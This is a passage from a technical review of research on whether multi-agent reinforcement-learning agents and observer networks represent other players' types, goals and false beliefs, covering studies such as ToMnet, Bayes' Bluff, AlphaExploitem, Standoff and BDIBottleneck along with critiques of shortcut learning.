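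The other problem is that B moves exactly as A would with B's assignment. If A always steps left early when its own goal is on the left, the network can use the same rule to infer B's goal from B's early step. This inference might be a form of simulation, as in the agent that Raileanu and colleagues designed to infer goals with its own policy. It might also fail if B is replaced by an agent that walks up the middle first and turns late. Cao plans to train the agents with separate networks.

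A follow-up with ready-made agents for the cooking game Overcooked was no more successful. These agents' memory is a single list of 64 numbers for the whole kitchen, whereas the Sokoban network has separate activations for each square. Adding a probe's weights for "dish" lowered the team's score by 20 points, but Cao couldn't tell whether the agent now represented a dish in a certain place, a dish in its partner's hands or something else. He also considered two-player Sokoban, but on ordinary levels one agent solved the puzzle while the other stood in a corner.

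### Mice and separately trained agents

Two studies from the University of California, Los Angeles avoid the shared-weights problem. Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex of pairs of mice as they interacted, and looked for patterns of activity that rose and fell together in the two brains. These patterns made up about 30% of the variation in the activity of one type of neuron, which inhibits other neurons, but about 5% in the most common type, which excites them.

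The team then trained two artificial agents with separate networks and memories of 256 units each. An "explorer" earns reward for visiting new tiles, and a "chaser" tries to block it by bumping into it. Each agent sees only part of the arena. To find shared patterns, the team took the chaser's activations x and the explorer's activations y over time and looked for the directions a and b that maximise

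covariance of (a · x) and (b · y)

The researchers then searched for more pairs of directions at right angles to those already found. Pairs of trained agents shared several patterns. Agents trained without any reward for colliding shared almost none, even when they could see each other.

Classifiers could also detect from an agent's activations whether its partner was approaching or escaping. The chaser represented its partner's behavior more strongly than the explorer did, and chasers with stronger representations caught the explorer more often. This fits Mon-Williams and colleagues' finding that soup-making agents represent a partner mainly when doing so is useful.

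For the intervention, the team removed the chaser's ten strongest shared patterns before the network chose each move:

x′ = x − sum over k of (aₖ · x) aₖ

The chaser then collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view less of the time, and stayed farther away. Removing a similar amount of random variation had no significant effect.

UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior* calls this direct evidence that synchronized patterns drive social interaction, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. The ten patterns probably contain the explorer's position and the chaser's own pursuit, since both change as the two agents interact. A chaser without that information would perform badly whether or not synchrony matters in itself. The experiment also doesn't show that the chaser represents a goal, because approaching and escaping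 are behaviors and the explorer's goals were the same in every game. To show that it does, the team would need explorers with different goals and a change that makes the chaser treat one kind of explorer as the other.

### Waiting for a partner

In *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a more targeted intervention in a cooperative task. Two mice separated by a divider received water only if both poked their noses into a port within a short time of each other, eventually 0.75 seconds. In the artificial version, two agents with separate networks had to reach their ports within two time steps of each other and then collect water elsewhere. The ports moved between trials, so the agents couldn't succeed by timing alone.

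Trained agents waited or stepped back when their partner was still far from its port. Compared with agents that had learned to collect water independently, more of the variation in their activations reflected the partner's position and less reflected their own. The team also identified two kinds of unit:

- "Proceed" units were more active when both agents were near their ports.
- "Hold" units were more active when the agent was near its port and its partner was far away.

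Removing either the proceed units or the hold units reduced the number of successful trials. Without the proceed units, the agents poked 73% less often. Without the hold units, they poked about as often as before but more often at the wrong time. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units had little effect.

This is the strongest evidence among these studies that an agent uses what it represents about another, because each removal had the specific effect one would expect from what the units respond to. However, a hold unit doesn't have to represent a goal. It could compare the partner's distance from its port with the agent's distance from its own, both of which the network can calculate from its input. The agents' value estimates also rose when a partner poked, but only if the agent was within a step or two of its own port. The partner's action thus mattered when it gave the agent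 a chance of reward, much as a landmark agent needs information only about whether its own landmark will be free.

Jiang and colleagues' task could be a better test because each agent alternates between two destinations. A partner two steps from its port may be arriving to poke or leaving to drink. A unit that represents the partner's destination would respond differently in these two cases, while a unit that tracks only distance would respond the same way in both. Researchers could separate destination from direction of movement by swapping the port and the water in full view while the partner is on its way to poke. If the agent represents its partner's goal, it should predict the partner's turn before the partner makes it.

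## Can an agent work out what type of opponent it faces?

Some facts about a player last for a whole match, such as how often it bluffs or how quickly it works, while others, such as a partner's destination, may change in every episode. Game theorists call a lasting fact the player's type. An agent that identifies the type early can use it in every later round.

*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) defines a type as a complete behavior, made up of a player's preferences and how it chooses actions. The paper traces the idea to Harsanyi, who used it in 1967 for games in which players lack information about one another. In practice, the paper treats a type as a black box that takes the history of the game and returns a probability for each action. A type can therefore include a goal, but an agent can use types without representing goals.

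### Three raises

Suppose a poker opponent is equally likely to be aggressive, raising 60% of the time, or cautious, raising 20% of the time. After three raises in a row,

P(aggressive) = (0.5 × 0.6³) / (0.5 × 0.6³ + 0.5 × 0.2³) = 96%

The agent uses Bayes' rule here too, with types in place of hidden cards. Each raise triples the odds that the opponent is aggressive, and each decision not to raise halves them. The agent forecasts the next action by averaging over the types, weighted by their probabilities. The chance of another raise is 0.964 × 0.6 + 0.036 × 0.2 = 59%, up from 40% before the first raise.

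The calculation compares only the types on the agent's list. If the opponent actually raises 45% of the time, then after 45 raises in 100 decisions the odds are 3⁴⁵ to 2⁵⁵, or about 80,000 to 1, in favor of the aggressive type. The agent is then almost certain that it faces the aggressive type, which is false, and further evidence usually makes it more certain. Albrecht and colleagues therefore add a statistical test during the game to check whether the opponent's actions fit the assumed type at all.

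### Bayes' Bluff

Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2005), in *Bayes' Bluff*, applied this method to poker. Their types are whole strategies. A strategy β gives a probability for each action with each possible hand. If both players show their cards at the end, the agent can multiply the probabilities that β gives to the opponent's actions with the cards it held. If somebody folds, the opponent's cards stay hidden, so the agent adds up the products for every hand D that the opponent might have had:

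P(actions | β) ∝ sum over D of β(b₁ | D) × β(b₂ | D) × …

Here b₁, b₂ and so on are the opponent's actions. The team tested the method in Leduc hold'em, a small game they designed with six cards and two rounds of betting. The agent drew 1,000 candidate strategies at random and updated their probabilities after every hand. It did well against opponents drawn from the same distribution as its candidates, which is the most favorable case.

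The candidates represented an equilibrium opponent poorly, but one candidate still came to dominate the others in fewer than 20 hands against it. Vexbot, a rival program that tallied actions without any starting assumptions, could come to predict that its opponent always had a winning hand. It then folded so often that it never observed the cards that would have corrected the mistake.

Full Texas hold'em has too many situations for an agent to make a separate estimate in each. An expert therefore reduced each strategy to a few numbers, such as how often the player bluffs compared with the theoretical optimum. Five of the numbers describe how the opponent thinks the agent plays. These five are a simple form of belief attribution, but the expert built them in. The method also assumes that the opponent never changes its strategy, so it can't represent an opponent that learns.

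### How training can produce the same inference

A network with memory can learn to infer its opponent's type without being instructed to. Suppose it faces a new opponent in each match, either aggressive or cautious. If it earns more by anticipating raises, training favors keeping the information needed to predict them. In this example, counts of the opponent's raises and other decisions are enough. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) describes such training as turning probabilistic inference into curve fitting, and lists generalization beyond the training distribution as a remaining challenge.

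Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on 14 simple tasks without other players, such as choosing between two slot machines with unknown payout rates. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like ideal Bayesian agents. The team could also translate the networks' memory states into the running totals that a Bayesian agent would keep, and back again, with little error. But the states of untrained networks often matched about as closely, because even a random network with memory retains traces of its past inputs. The evidence from memory is therefore weaker than the evidence from behavior.

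In the example with two types, a belief about the type is also hard to distinguish from a forecast. The forecast is always 0.2 + 0.4 × P(aggressive), so each can be calculated from the other. Representing a type goes beyond making a forecast only when the same information supports different forecasts in different situations.

The soup-making agents of Mon-Williams and colleagues show this kind of inference about partners. Probes for the partner's speed at each task did no better than chance at the start of an episode, but improved as the agent gained experience with the partner. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through with one that had the opposite strengths. The agent reassigned the tasks and soup production recovered, although the agent had been trained with such switches.

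Agents that couldn't see their partner also adapted. They delivered an average of 9.4 soups per episode with unfamiliar partners, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with only one partner and 1.1 for agents without memory. But probes could also predict a partner's speed from the memory of sighted agents trained with one partner, though less accurately. A fast partner changes what happens in the kitchen, so a record of recent events contains some information about speed even if the agent hasn't learned to track it.

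### Inferring the other player in a prisoner's dilemma

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents with memory on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each of 100 rounds, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting gives a player a higher reward in any single round, whatever the other player does, but both players get more if both cooperate than if both defect.

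Each agent played half of its matches against another learning agent and half against a simple program. Such a program is defined by its probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents had to work out what type of opponent they faced from its choices. The learning agents learned to cooperate with each other, but they ended up defecting when they were told who the other player was or when the simple programs were removed from training.

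It may seem odd that agents cooperate only if they have to work out whom they are playing. The explanation that Weis and colleagues give has three steps, each of which they tested separately:

1. An agent that trains against many simple programs learns to adapt to each one during a match.
2. A new agent trained against this adaptive agent learns to extort it. The newcomer gets it to cooperate while taking a larger share of the points.
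3. When two extorting agents train against each other, each pushes the other toward cooperation.

An agent that adapts to its opponent can therefore be manipulated, like the guard in the cup game who noticed the runner's preference for gold. The results depend on the agents' ability to respond to the other player, but for that they would need only a record of how that player reacts to each outcome. There is nothing else to discover about the simple programs, and the team studied the agents' play without probing their activations.

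### Encoders and Self Other-Modeling

Designers can also train part of an agent specifically to represent the other player. A common method uses an encoder, a network that turns the agent's own observations and past actions into a short list of numbers, z. During training, a decoder has to reconstruct the other player's action from z, and both networks adjust to reduce the error

‖decoder(z) − other player's action‖²

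The designers then discard the decoder and give the policy z, the summary of the opponent. Because z only has to help reconstruct actions, it may contain a habit, a goal or any other pattern that helps with reconstruction. ToMnet, an observer network, produces similar summaries of the agents it observes.

Self Other-Modeling, the method from *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* in which an agent infers another's goal with its own policy, produces an explicit estimate of that goal, g. The agent uses g to choose its own moves and, after each action a by the other player, adjusts g to make that action more probable:

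maximise over g: log π(a | other's position, g, own goal)

In one test, two agents collected coins of three colors on a grid. Each had a secret target color, and their shared reward was

(coins of one target color)² + (coins of the other)² − (coins of the third color)²

An agent should therefore collect its partner's color and leave the third color alone. Agents using Self Other-Modeling collected significantly more coins of their partner's color than of the third. Two comparison agents had instead learned to predict their partner's next action, and their predictions were correct about half the time. They still collected as many coins of the third color as of their partner's, so predicting actions fairly well did not give them a usable estimate of their partner's goal.

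The method also helped in a competitive game where two agents needed the same scarce ingredients for different recipes. Agents using it won 75% to 80% of games against agents that didn't explicitly estimate the other's goal. Across three games, they settled on the other agent's correct goal in 60% to 80% of episodes. However, they chose from a fixed list of goals and had trained alongside their partners and opponents. Raileanu and colleagues left tests with new agents to future work, so these results don't show that the method can infer the goals of players who act differently from the agent using it.

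### AlphaExploitem's record of past hands

The poker agent AlphaExploitem has no built-in list of types or goals. Murgoci and colleagues trained it against three pools of opponents:

- A league of its strongest past versions.
- A set of handwritten programs with exploitable habits, seven for Kuhn poker and eight for Leduc. In Leduc, for example, the "maniac" raises 95% of the time and the "folder" folds 95% of the time.
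- A buffer of older versions of itself, which can also use the record of earlier hands.

The agent processes the current hand separately from earlier ones. One transformer turns the actions and revealed cards of each earlier hand into a vector, and another combines these vectors into a summary of the match so far. The agent learned what to include in this summary by training to increase its winnings, since the designers did not specify which statistics it should contain.

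The table compares AlphaExploitem's winnings in Kuhn and Leduc poker with two benchmarks, all in big blinds per hand. "Familiar" programs are the handwritten ones the agent faced in training, and "unfamiliar" programs are ones it had not faced before the test. The best possible result is what a player would win if it knew each program's strategy exactly.

| | Kuhn, familiar | Kuhn, unfamiliar | Leduc, familiar | Leduc, unfamiliar |
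|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| AlphaExploitem, earlier hands hidden | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| AlphaExploitem | 0.38 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| Best possible | 0.41 | 0.20 | 1.53 | 1.92 |
| AlphaExploitem's share of the best possible | 94% | 49% | 72% | 60% |

A baseline agent that trained only against a league and had no record of earlier hands won about 0.03 against the familiar programs in Kuhn poker and 0.5 in Leduc poker. With the earlier hands hidden, AlphaExploitem did roughly as well as this baseline, and it won about as much from unfamiliar programs as an equilibrium strategy does.

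In Leduc, AlphaExploitem won slightly more from unfamiliar programs than from familiar ones. Murgoci and colleagues take this as a sign that it learned features of whole classes of opponents instead of just memorising individual programs. But the unfamiliar programs were easier to beat, so the agent generalises less well than its raw winnings suggest. As a share of the best possible result, its winnings fell from 72% against familiar programs to 60% against unfamiliar ones in Leduc, and from 94% to 49% in Kuhn.

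Most of the unfamiliar programs also resemble ones from training. One is a less aggressive maniac that raises 75% of the time, and another switches between two familiar styles every 50 hands. A harder case is a Leduc program that bluffs heavily without a pair and holds back with one, the reverse of sensible play. AlphaExploitem's gains over the baselines were among the largest against programs that bluff this way, which is better evidence that it can exploit new combinations of habits.

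### No single definition of intention

Designers who train an encoder have to decide what it should predict. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) argue that no single choice works for every game. In rock-paper-scissors, only the opponent's next action matters, while a chess player also needs to anticipate later positions.

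They gave an agent four encoders, which predict the opponent's next action, what the opponent currently observes, the future state of the game, and the agent's own future rewards. Another network combines the four outputs e₁ to e₄ into one summary:

z = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃ + w₄e₄

This network learns from reward how to choose the weights, which can differ for each number in the summary and change from moment to moment.

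The team then tested each encoder alone. Predicting future rewards worked best in a predator-prey game and a food-gathering game but did poorly in Kuhn poker, where predicting the opponent's observations, which include its card, was more useful. Predicting actions generally worked poorly but did well in simulated football. Each encoder did badly in at least one game. Combining them matched or beat the best single encoder in three of the four games and came slightly behind it in Kuhn poker.

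These results are a reason to use the word "intention" carefully. An encoder that predicts the agent's own rewards represents the opponent by its effect on the agent, which may be all the agent needs. A probe on this encoder's output identified which familiar opponent the agent was facing better than a probe on an untrained encoder did. But an agent can recognise an opponent without knowing what it wants.

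The new method and the methods it was compared with generally did worse against unfamiliar opponents. The Kuhn poker test was also fairly easy. Two probabilities define each opponent in this test, and the possible opponents fall into six groups, each with its own best counter-strategy. The unfamiliar opponents included one from each group. An agent could therefore do well by identifying which group its opponent belonged to.

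### Success with strangers

An agent can do well with unfamiliar players without inferring their type, because a robust way of playing can suit many partners. Similarly, an equilibrium strategy protects a poker player from every opponent. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) found that, in the domain it tested, agents trained by a standard self-play method coped with new teammates about as well as agents trained with a changing set of partners. The comparisons with hidden histories and memoryless agents are therefore needed to show how much of an agent's success depends on what it has observed about a particular player.

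People are a demanding test because they rarely closely resemble the partners an agent trained with. In a study with 119 participants, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) found that an agent using learned strategy types achieved higher team scores than two baselines. But *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) describes training with a population of partners as often specific to one task, with limited ability to adapt to partners outside that population. Some newer methods try to widen the population during training. For example, ROTATE, included in the software library *JaxAHT* (2026), keeps generating partners that target the agent's current weaknesses.

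### A habit, a skill or a goal?

AlphaExploitem's handwritten opponents are fixed tables of probabilities, so they have habits but no goals. An agent that represented them as trying to win would be mistaken. If the rules changed so that the lower hand won the pot, players who want to win would start raising with weak hands, while the handwritten programs would keep raising with the same cards as before. Training never included such a change, and a summary of habits was enough for both kinds of opponent.

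Mon-Williams and colleagues trained agents with partners of different speeds, and the agents came to represent this skill. They also succeeded with new test partners, including some slightly faster and some slightly slower than any in training, which suggests that they learned something like a scale of speed and not only a list of familiar partners.

There is much less evidence about goals, partly because researchers seldom vary them. According to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), most research on teamwork with unfamiliar partners varies the partners' styles of play, and the vast majority assumes that everyone shares one reward. An agent doesn't have to represent a goal separately if that goal never varies, as with Leela's self-play opponents.

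Partners in the coin game did have different goals. One of the comparison agents there had a general-purpose memory but no component for modeling others. It could have inferred its partner's color from the coins the partner picked up, but it collected no more of that color than of the third color. Varying the goals was therefore not enough in this case, though each agent had only ten moves, which left little time to identify the partner's color and act on it.

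## Do agents trained without language pass false-belief tests?

An opponent's type stays the same for a whole match, but its beliefs can become false partway through, for example when somebody swaps two cups behind its back. Since 2018, researchers have tested neural networks trained without text in similar situations. The best-known network to succeed only watches other agents. Networks that must choose an action based on another agent's false belief have also succeeded, but mostly in the kinds of cases they trained on.

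### An observer that never plays

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, built ToMnet, a network that predicts what agents in a grid world will do. Each agent moves around an 11-by-11 maze that contains four colored objects, and it prefers one color. ToMnet has three parts:

1. The character net turns each of the agent's past episodes into a vector and adds the vectors up. The sum, e_char, is a summary of this particular agent.
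2. The mental state net reads e_char and the agent's moves so far in the current episode, and produces a second summary, e_mental.
3. The prediction net receives both summaries and the current maze. It predicts the agent's next move, which object the agent will take and which squares it will visit.

The designers chose these names, but e_mental doesn't have to represent a mental state. Training only reduces prediction errors, much as Maia's training reduced errors in predicting human chess moves.

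ToMnet is trained by supervised learning, with the agents' recorded behavior as the correct answers. It sees the whole maze, never moves and earns no reward. It has no plans of its own, so the own-plan test doesn't apply. Its success also can't show that training by reward would produce the same abilities.

One early experiment tested whether ToMnet could infer goals. Moving carried a high penalty for a fifth of the agents, so they usually took the closest object. After watching an agent take a long route to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would go for orange from anywhere in a new maze. After watching an agent take the shortest path to a green object, ToMnet generally predicted that the agent would take a nearby object. The objects were in new places each time, so ToMnet could not have made these predictions from a tally of past moves alone.

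### Sally and Anne in a maze

For the false-belief test, Rabinowitz and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents that had memory. The agents could see only the 5-by-5 area around them, and each had to step on a star before going to its preferred object. When an agent reached the star, the four objects had a 10% chance of instantly changing places. If this happened out of view, the agent's next move was the same as if nothing had changed, and it corrected its course later. ToMnet, which could see every swap, was trained on 40 of these agents and tested on 40 others.

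In a version modeled on the Sally-Anne test, the agent sees its preferred blue object, walks away to the right to reach the star, and would normally turn back left. The team measured how much a swap reduced the probability of turning back:

reduction = (P(left | no swap) − P(left | swap)) / P(left | no swap)

For example, if a swap lowers the probability from 80% to 20%, the reduction is 75%. The agents' actual reduction was large when the blue object had been within two squares of them, where they could see it disappear. When it had been farther away, a swap made no difference. ToMnet predicted this pattern, so it predicted that agents would go back for an object even when ToMnet's own input showed that the object had moved.

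In ordinary mazes, ToMnet did not learn a sharp boundary at the edge of an agent's view, and its predictions overstated how much distant swaps affected the agents. But when it was trained on agents with different fields of view, from 3-by-3 to 9-by-9, it inferred from each agent's past behavior roughly how far that agent could see. Mao and colleagues describe a later variant of the test in which colored doors change places while an agent is fetching a key.

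### Did ToMnet learn the answer from the swaps?

ToMnet could have directly learned a rule about behavior, namely that agents ignore swaps more than two squares away. It had plenty of opportunity to do so, since swaps occurred at one in ten visits to the star and training used 32 million samples. A replication in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a version called ToMnet-N, attributing the network's success mainly to patterns in the training data, about 10% of which consisted of false-belief scenarios.

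Rabinowitz and colleagues had already trained another ToMnet on the same agents in mazes where the objects never moved, then tested it on swaps. Its predictions were qualitatively the same as the first network's. Memorised swaps can't explain this result, because the training data contained none.

This result can still be interpreted in two ways. If objects never move during training, they are always where the agent saw them, so training doesn't determine whether ToMnet uses an object's current location or the location where the agent saw it. A network that happened to use the location where the agent saw it would be tracking registration, the simple stand-in for belief that Butterfill and Apperly proposed. Alternatively, ToMnet may have learned only that agents with a narrow view respond mostly to what is near them, so a distant change hardly affects its forecast.

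The test with the blue object could help separate these explanations, because an observer that paid little attention to distant objects could not confidently predict that the agent would turn back for one. However, the published result without swaps in training comes from ordinary mazes, not this test.

### Training a network to report beliefs

In another experiment, ToMnet had to predict the agents' beliefs as well as their behavior. The team first trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, by giving a probability to each of the 121 squares and to the possibility that the object was absent. They then trained ToMnet to predict these reports from behavior alone, by reducing

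−sum over s of b(s) log b̂(s)

Here, s is a possible location, b is the agent's report and b̂ is ToMnet's prediction of it. ToMnet correctly predicted that agents with narrower views would be more likely to report false beliefs.

The designers supplied beliefs as training targets, so this experiment shows that a network can learn to infer beliefs from behavior, but not that it would do so without those targets. The agents also reported their beliefs through a side output that did not affect their moves. Rabinowitz and colleagues concede that the method will probably not scale in its current form, because observers outside a simulation rarely have such direct access to others' beliefs.

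In the ToMnet paper, the experiment closest to an intervention test gave the network the wrong agent's summaries. With several kinds of agent, ToMnet's average error in predicting which objects an agent would take was 0.14. The error rose to 0.78 with another agent's e_char, which summarizes who the agent is, and to 0.23 with another agent's e_mental, which summarizes what has happened to the agent in the current episode. ToMnet therefore uses both summaries, but relies much more on e_char for this prediction. The swapped e_mental may also contain the agent's recent movements, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a belief.

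### Food that a rival can see

*What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?* (2018) proposed the chimpanzee food competition as a task for agents trained by reward, because getting food is a clear goal. In Labash and colleagues' version, the best type of agent took the food in 93.38% of cases where the dominant agent couldn't see it and avoided it in 99.3% of cases where the dominant agent could.

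Success depended heavily on how the agent received information. The best type saw the world from its own position and moved relative to the direction it was facing, while one of the other three types took the food in only 32.59% of safe cases. A fixed map made it harder for agents to learn to act on what the dominant could see, but networks trained only to judge whether the dominant could see the food did better with the map than with the agent's own view. Their accuracy passed 90% after four rounds of training with the map, compared with about 83% after 20 rounds with the agent's own view.

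In three of the four types of agent, linear probes could reliably read whether the dominant saw the food. This information was easier to read in deeper layers than in the raw input, so these agents pass the input test. But the task doesn't involve false beliefs, because the food never moves. It doesn't test transfer either, since the agents trained on the same task for 20 million steps and the final evaluation covered every possible starting arrangement. Labash and colleagues call the result "level 0" perspective taking, because children and chimpanzees solve comparable tasks without being trained on them.

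### Standoff and the untrained belief states

*Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) added false beliefs to the food competition. Somebody hides a large and a small treat in two of five boxes and may then move the treats. A wall sometimes blocks the opponent's view. The player has to pick the box with the best treat it can get, and if both choose the same box, the opponent wins.

In one trial, the large treat goes into one box while a wall blocks the opponent's view. The opponent then watches the small treat go into a second box. The wall goes up again, and the two treats change places. The opponent goes to the second box for the small treat but finds the large one, so the player should take the small treat, even though the opponent doesn't know the large one exists. A rule such as "take the large treat if the opponent never saw it" would fail in this trial.

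For each of the two treats, the opponent may have a true belief, a false belief or no belief, which makes nine combinations. Michelson and colleagues generated 47,040 trials covering all nine, with and without an opponent. They trained a network with memory but no component for modeling others. Like ToMnet, the network learned from correct answers instead of rewards, but it had to choose the player's box, not just predict the opponent's choice.

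The network chose correctly in at least 97% of trials of the kinds it had trained on. To test transfer, the team trained it on every trial without an opponent, but on only one of the nine belief combinations with an opponent. It was nearly perfect on other combinations that called for the same size of treat, and did poorly on the rest. For example, a network whose training opponents were all fully informed did poorly with ignorant or mistaken ones. It had apparently learned something like "if there is an opponent, take the small treat".

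That failure comes partly from the training data. If every opponent knows where the large treat is, the data contain no examples that would teach the network that opponents act on their beliefs rather than on the facts. A chimpanzee in the original experiments could draw on years of living with others who had not seen everything it had.

### Which part fails to generalise?

In a second study, *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*, Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda looked for the source of the problem by dividing the player into parts. Some parts work out what the player sees, believes and should choose, and others do the same for the opponent. The player solved every trial when all the parts used handwritten rules. The team then replaced individual parts with small neural networks, which learned only from whether the final choice of box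 was right.

The part that detects when the opponent's view is blocked generalised worst. After training on simpler trials, players that learned only this part chose correctly in just 40% to 52% of the complex trials, which include all the false beliefs. Random choice would be right 20% of the time. The players' other parts followed correct rules, so failing to track what the opponent had seen was enough to cause most of the errors. The part that forms the opponent's beliefs, however, generalised to false beliefs once training included simple cases of ignorance.

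The team also tested whether a player could reuse its own reasoning to understand its opponent, an idea from simulation theory, by making the player's parts share weights with the opponent's parts. This did not consistently improve generalisation, even when the team hid some events from the player during training to give it experience of missing information.

Some evidence suggests that reward-trained agents would benefit from tracking beliefs better. In *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind*, Sclar, Neubig and Bisk created a world where every agent can see, move, speak and listen. According to Michelson and colleagues' summary, agents that acted on estimates of others' beliefs did better than agents without such estimates, but much worse than agents that received the others' true beliefs.

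### Separate channels for beliefs and desires

Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, trained an observer model whose representations of beliefs and desires can be edited separately. The observer watches simulated pedestrians who choose among 24 destinations in six categories, such as places to get food. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and may wrongly believe that some destinations are closed. The pedestrian picks a category, then a destination within it that they believe is open, and takes a nearly shortest path there.

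The model, BDIBottleneck, estimates the pedestrian's preferences from ten past trips. It compares these with five recent trips to estimate which places the pedestrian believes are open. If someone who often went to a café has stopped going, for instance, they may think it has closed. The model then predicts the destination from three inputs:

predicted destination = F(estimated preferences, estimated beliefs, path so far)

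The researchers supplied the true preferences and beliefs during training. The next table shows how often each model's first choice was correct for new pedestrians whose patterns of false belief did not appear in training.

| Model | After half the path | After the whole path |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 27.5% | 43.8% |
| Same training as BDIBottleneck, but without the separate channels | 28.8% | 44.9% |
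| BDIBottleneck | 38.0% | 55.9% |
| Handwritten Bayesian model that assumes nearly shortest paths | 39.8% | 94.2% |

Most of the model's accuracy on the standard tests seems to come from preferences and the path. A version without the belief channel predicted destinations about as well as the full model, but a version without the preference channel did much worse. These cases may therefore be a weaker test of combining preferences with beliefs than they appear, even though both the preferences and the pattern of beliefs are new.

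The belief estimates themselves are weak. BDIBottleneck was right about 76.1% of individual beliefs, but pedestrians believe that most places are open, so a model that always answered "open" would get roughly 82% to 89% right. For the places that pedestrians believed were closed, BDIBottleneck scored 33.3% on F1, a measure combining precision and recall. Doering and colleagues point out that always answering "open" would score 0% on this measure. Always answering "closed" would do better, scoring between 20% and 31%. Both ranges assume that the eight training patterns are equally common. Pedestrians believed three to five places were closed in seven of those patterns, and none in the other.

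Editing the preference channel changed the predictions much more than editing the belief channel. When the team replaced a pedestrian's estimated preferences with a preference for another category halfway along the path, the probability of destinations in that category rose by 14 to 34 percentage points on average. Marking the pedestrian's true destination as believed closed lowered its probability by only 1.5 points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 points for new ones. The effect for familiar pedestrians was no longer clearly significant once the team grouped the results by pedestrian. The correct probability after the belief edit would be zero, because nobody in the simulation heads for a place they believe is closed.

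BDIBottleneck passes the intervention test convincingly for goals but only barely for beliefs. The simulator also computed where a pedestrian with the edited preferences or beliefs would go. The model's first choice matched that destination in 9% to 22% of cases after a change of preferences, but in only 6% to 9% after a change of beliefs.

### The shortcut criticism

A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answers in a test without the ability the test is meant to measure. In *Mind the gap*, Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) argue that shortcuts can explain many findings on theory of mind in deep learning, because the tasks have been too narrow. They recommend more complex, open-ended environments and think the main aim should be to study what the networks represent internally. The criticism applies to the perspective-taking agents, which three of these researchers had worked on.

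The table compares the studies on the tests most relevant to belief attribution.

| Study | Can the represented belief differ from reality? | Does it transfer to new cases? | Does it combine with goals in new pairings? | Does changing it change the output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMnet | Yes, or at least the predicted behavior can | Yes, to new agents and mazes, and to swaps | Not tested separately | Yes for whole summaries, untested for beliefs |
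| Labash and colleagues' agents | Not tested, only line of sight | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Standoff network | Its choices fit false beliefs after training on them | Mostly no | Not tested, since the opponent's goal never varies | Not tested |
| Standoff player in parts | Yes, by design | Poorly for what the opponent sees | Not tested, for the same reason | Yes, by design |
| BDIBottleneck | Yes, but inaccurately | Partly | Unclear, since accuracy depends little on beliefs | Slightly |

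The Standoff results support the criticism, because the network made the errors a shortcut would produce. ToMnet's success without swaps in training is the best evidence against it, because the most obvious shortcut was unavailable. Designers can also look for shortcuts before they train anything. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) reports that advanced language models found about 80% of the simple shortcuts in theory-of-mind datasets when simply asked to look for flaws. The same check might work on the rules of a grid world.

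Agents' beliefs are harder to verify in more open-ended environments. In a small simulation, researchers know exactly what each agent believes, so they can check a network's estimates and edits against the truth. Doering and colleagues consider this a necessary first step, because real records of behavior don't come with labels for beliefs. A cooking game could be a middle ground. *ToM2Vec* (2026) adds closed cupboards to Overcooked, so that a cook can have a false belief about what is inside one. Its agents use written reasoning about their partners, which makes them unsuitable for this question, but the kitchen doesn't require language. An agent trained there only on soup deliveries would have to learn that its partner will go to a cupboard without knowing that somebody has emptied it.
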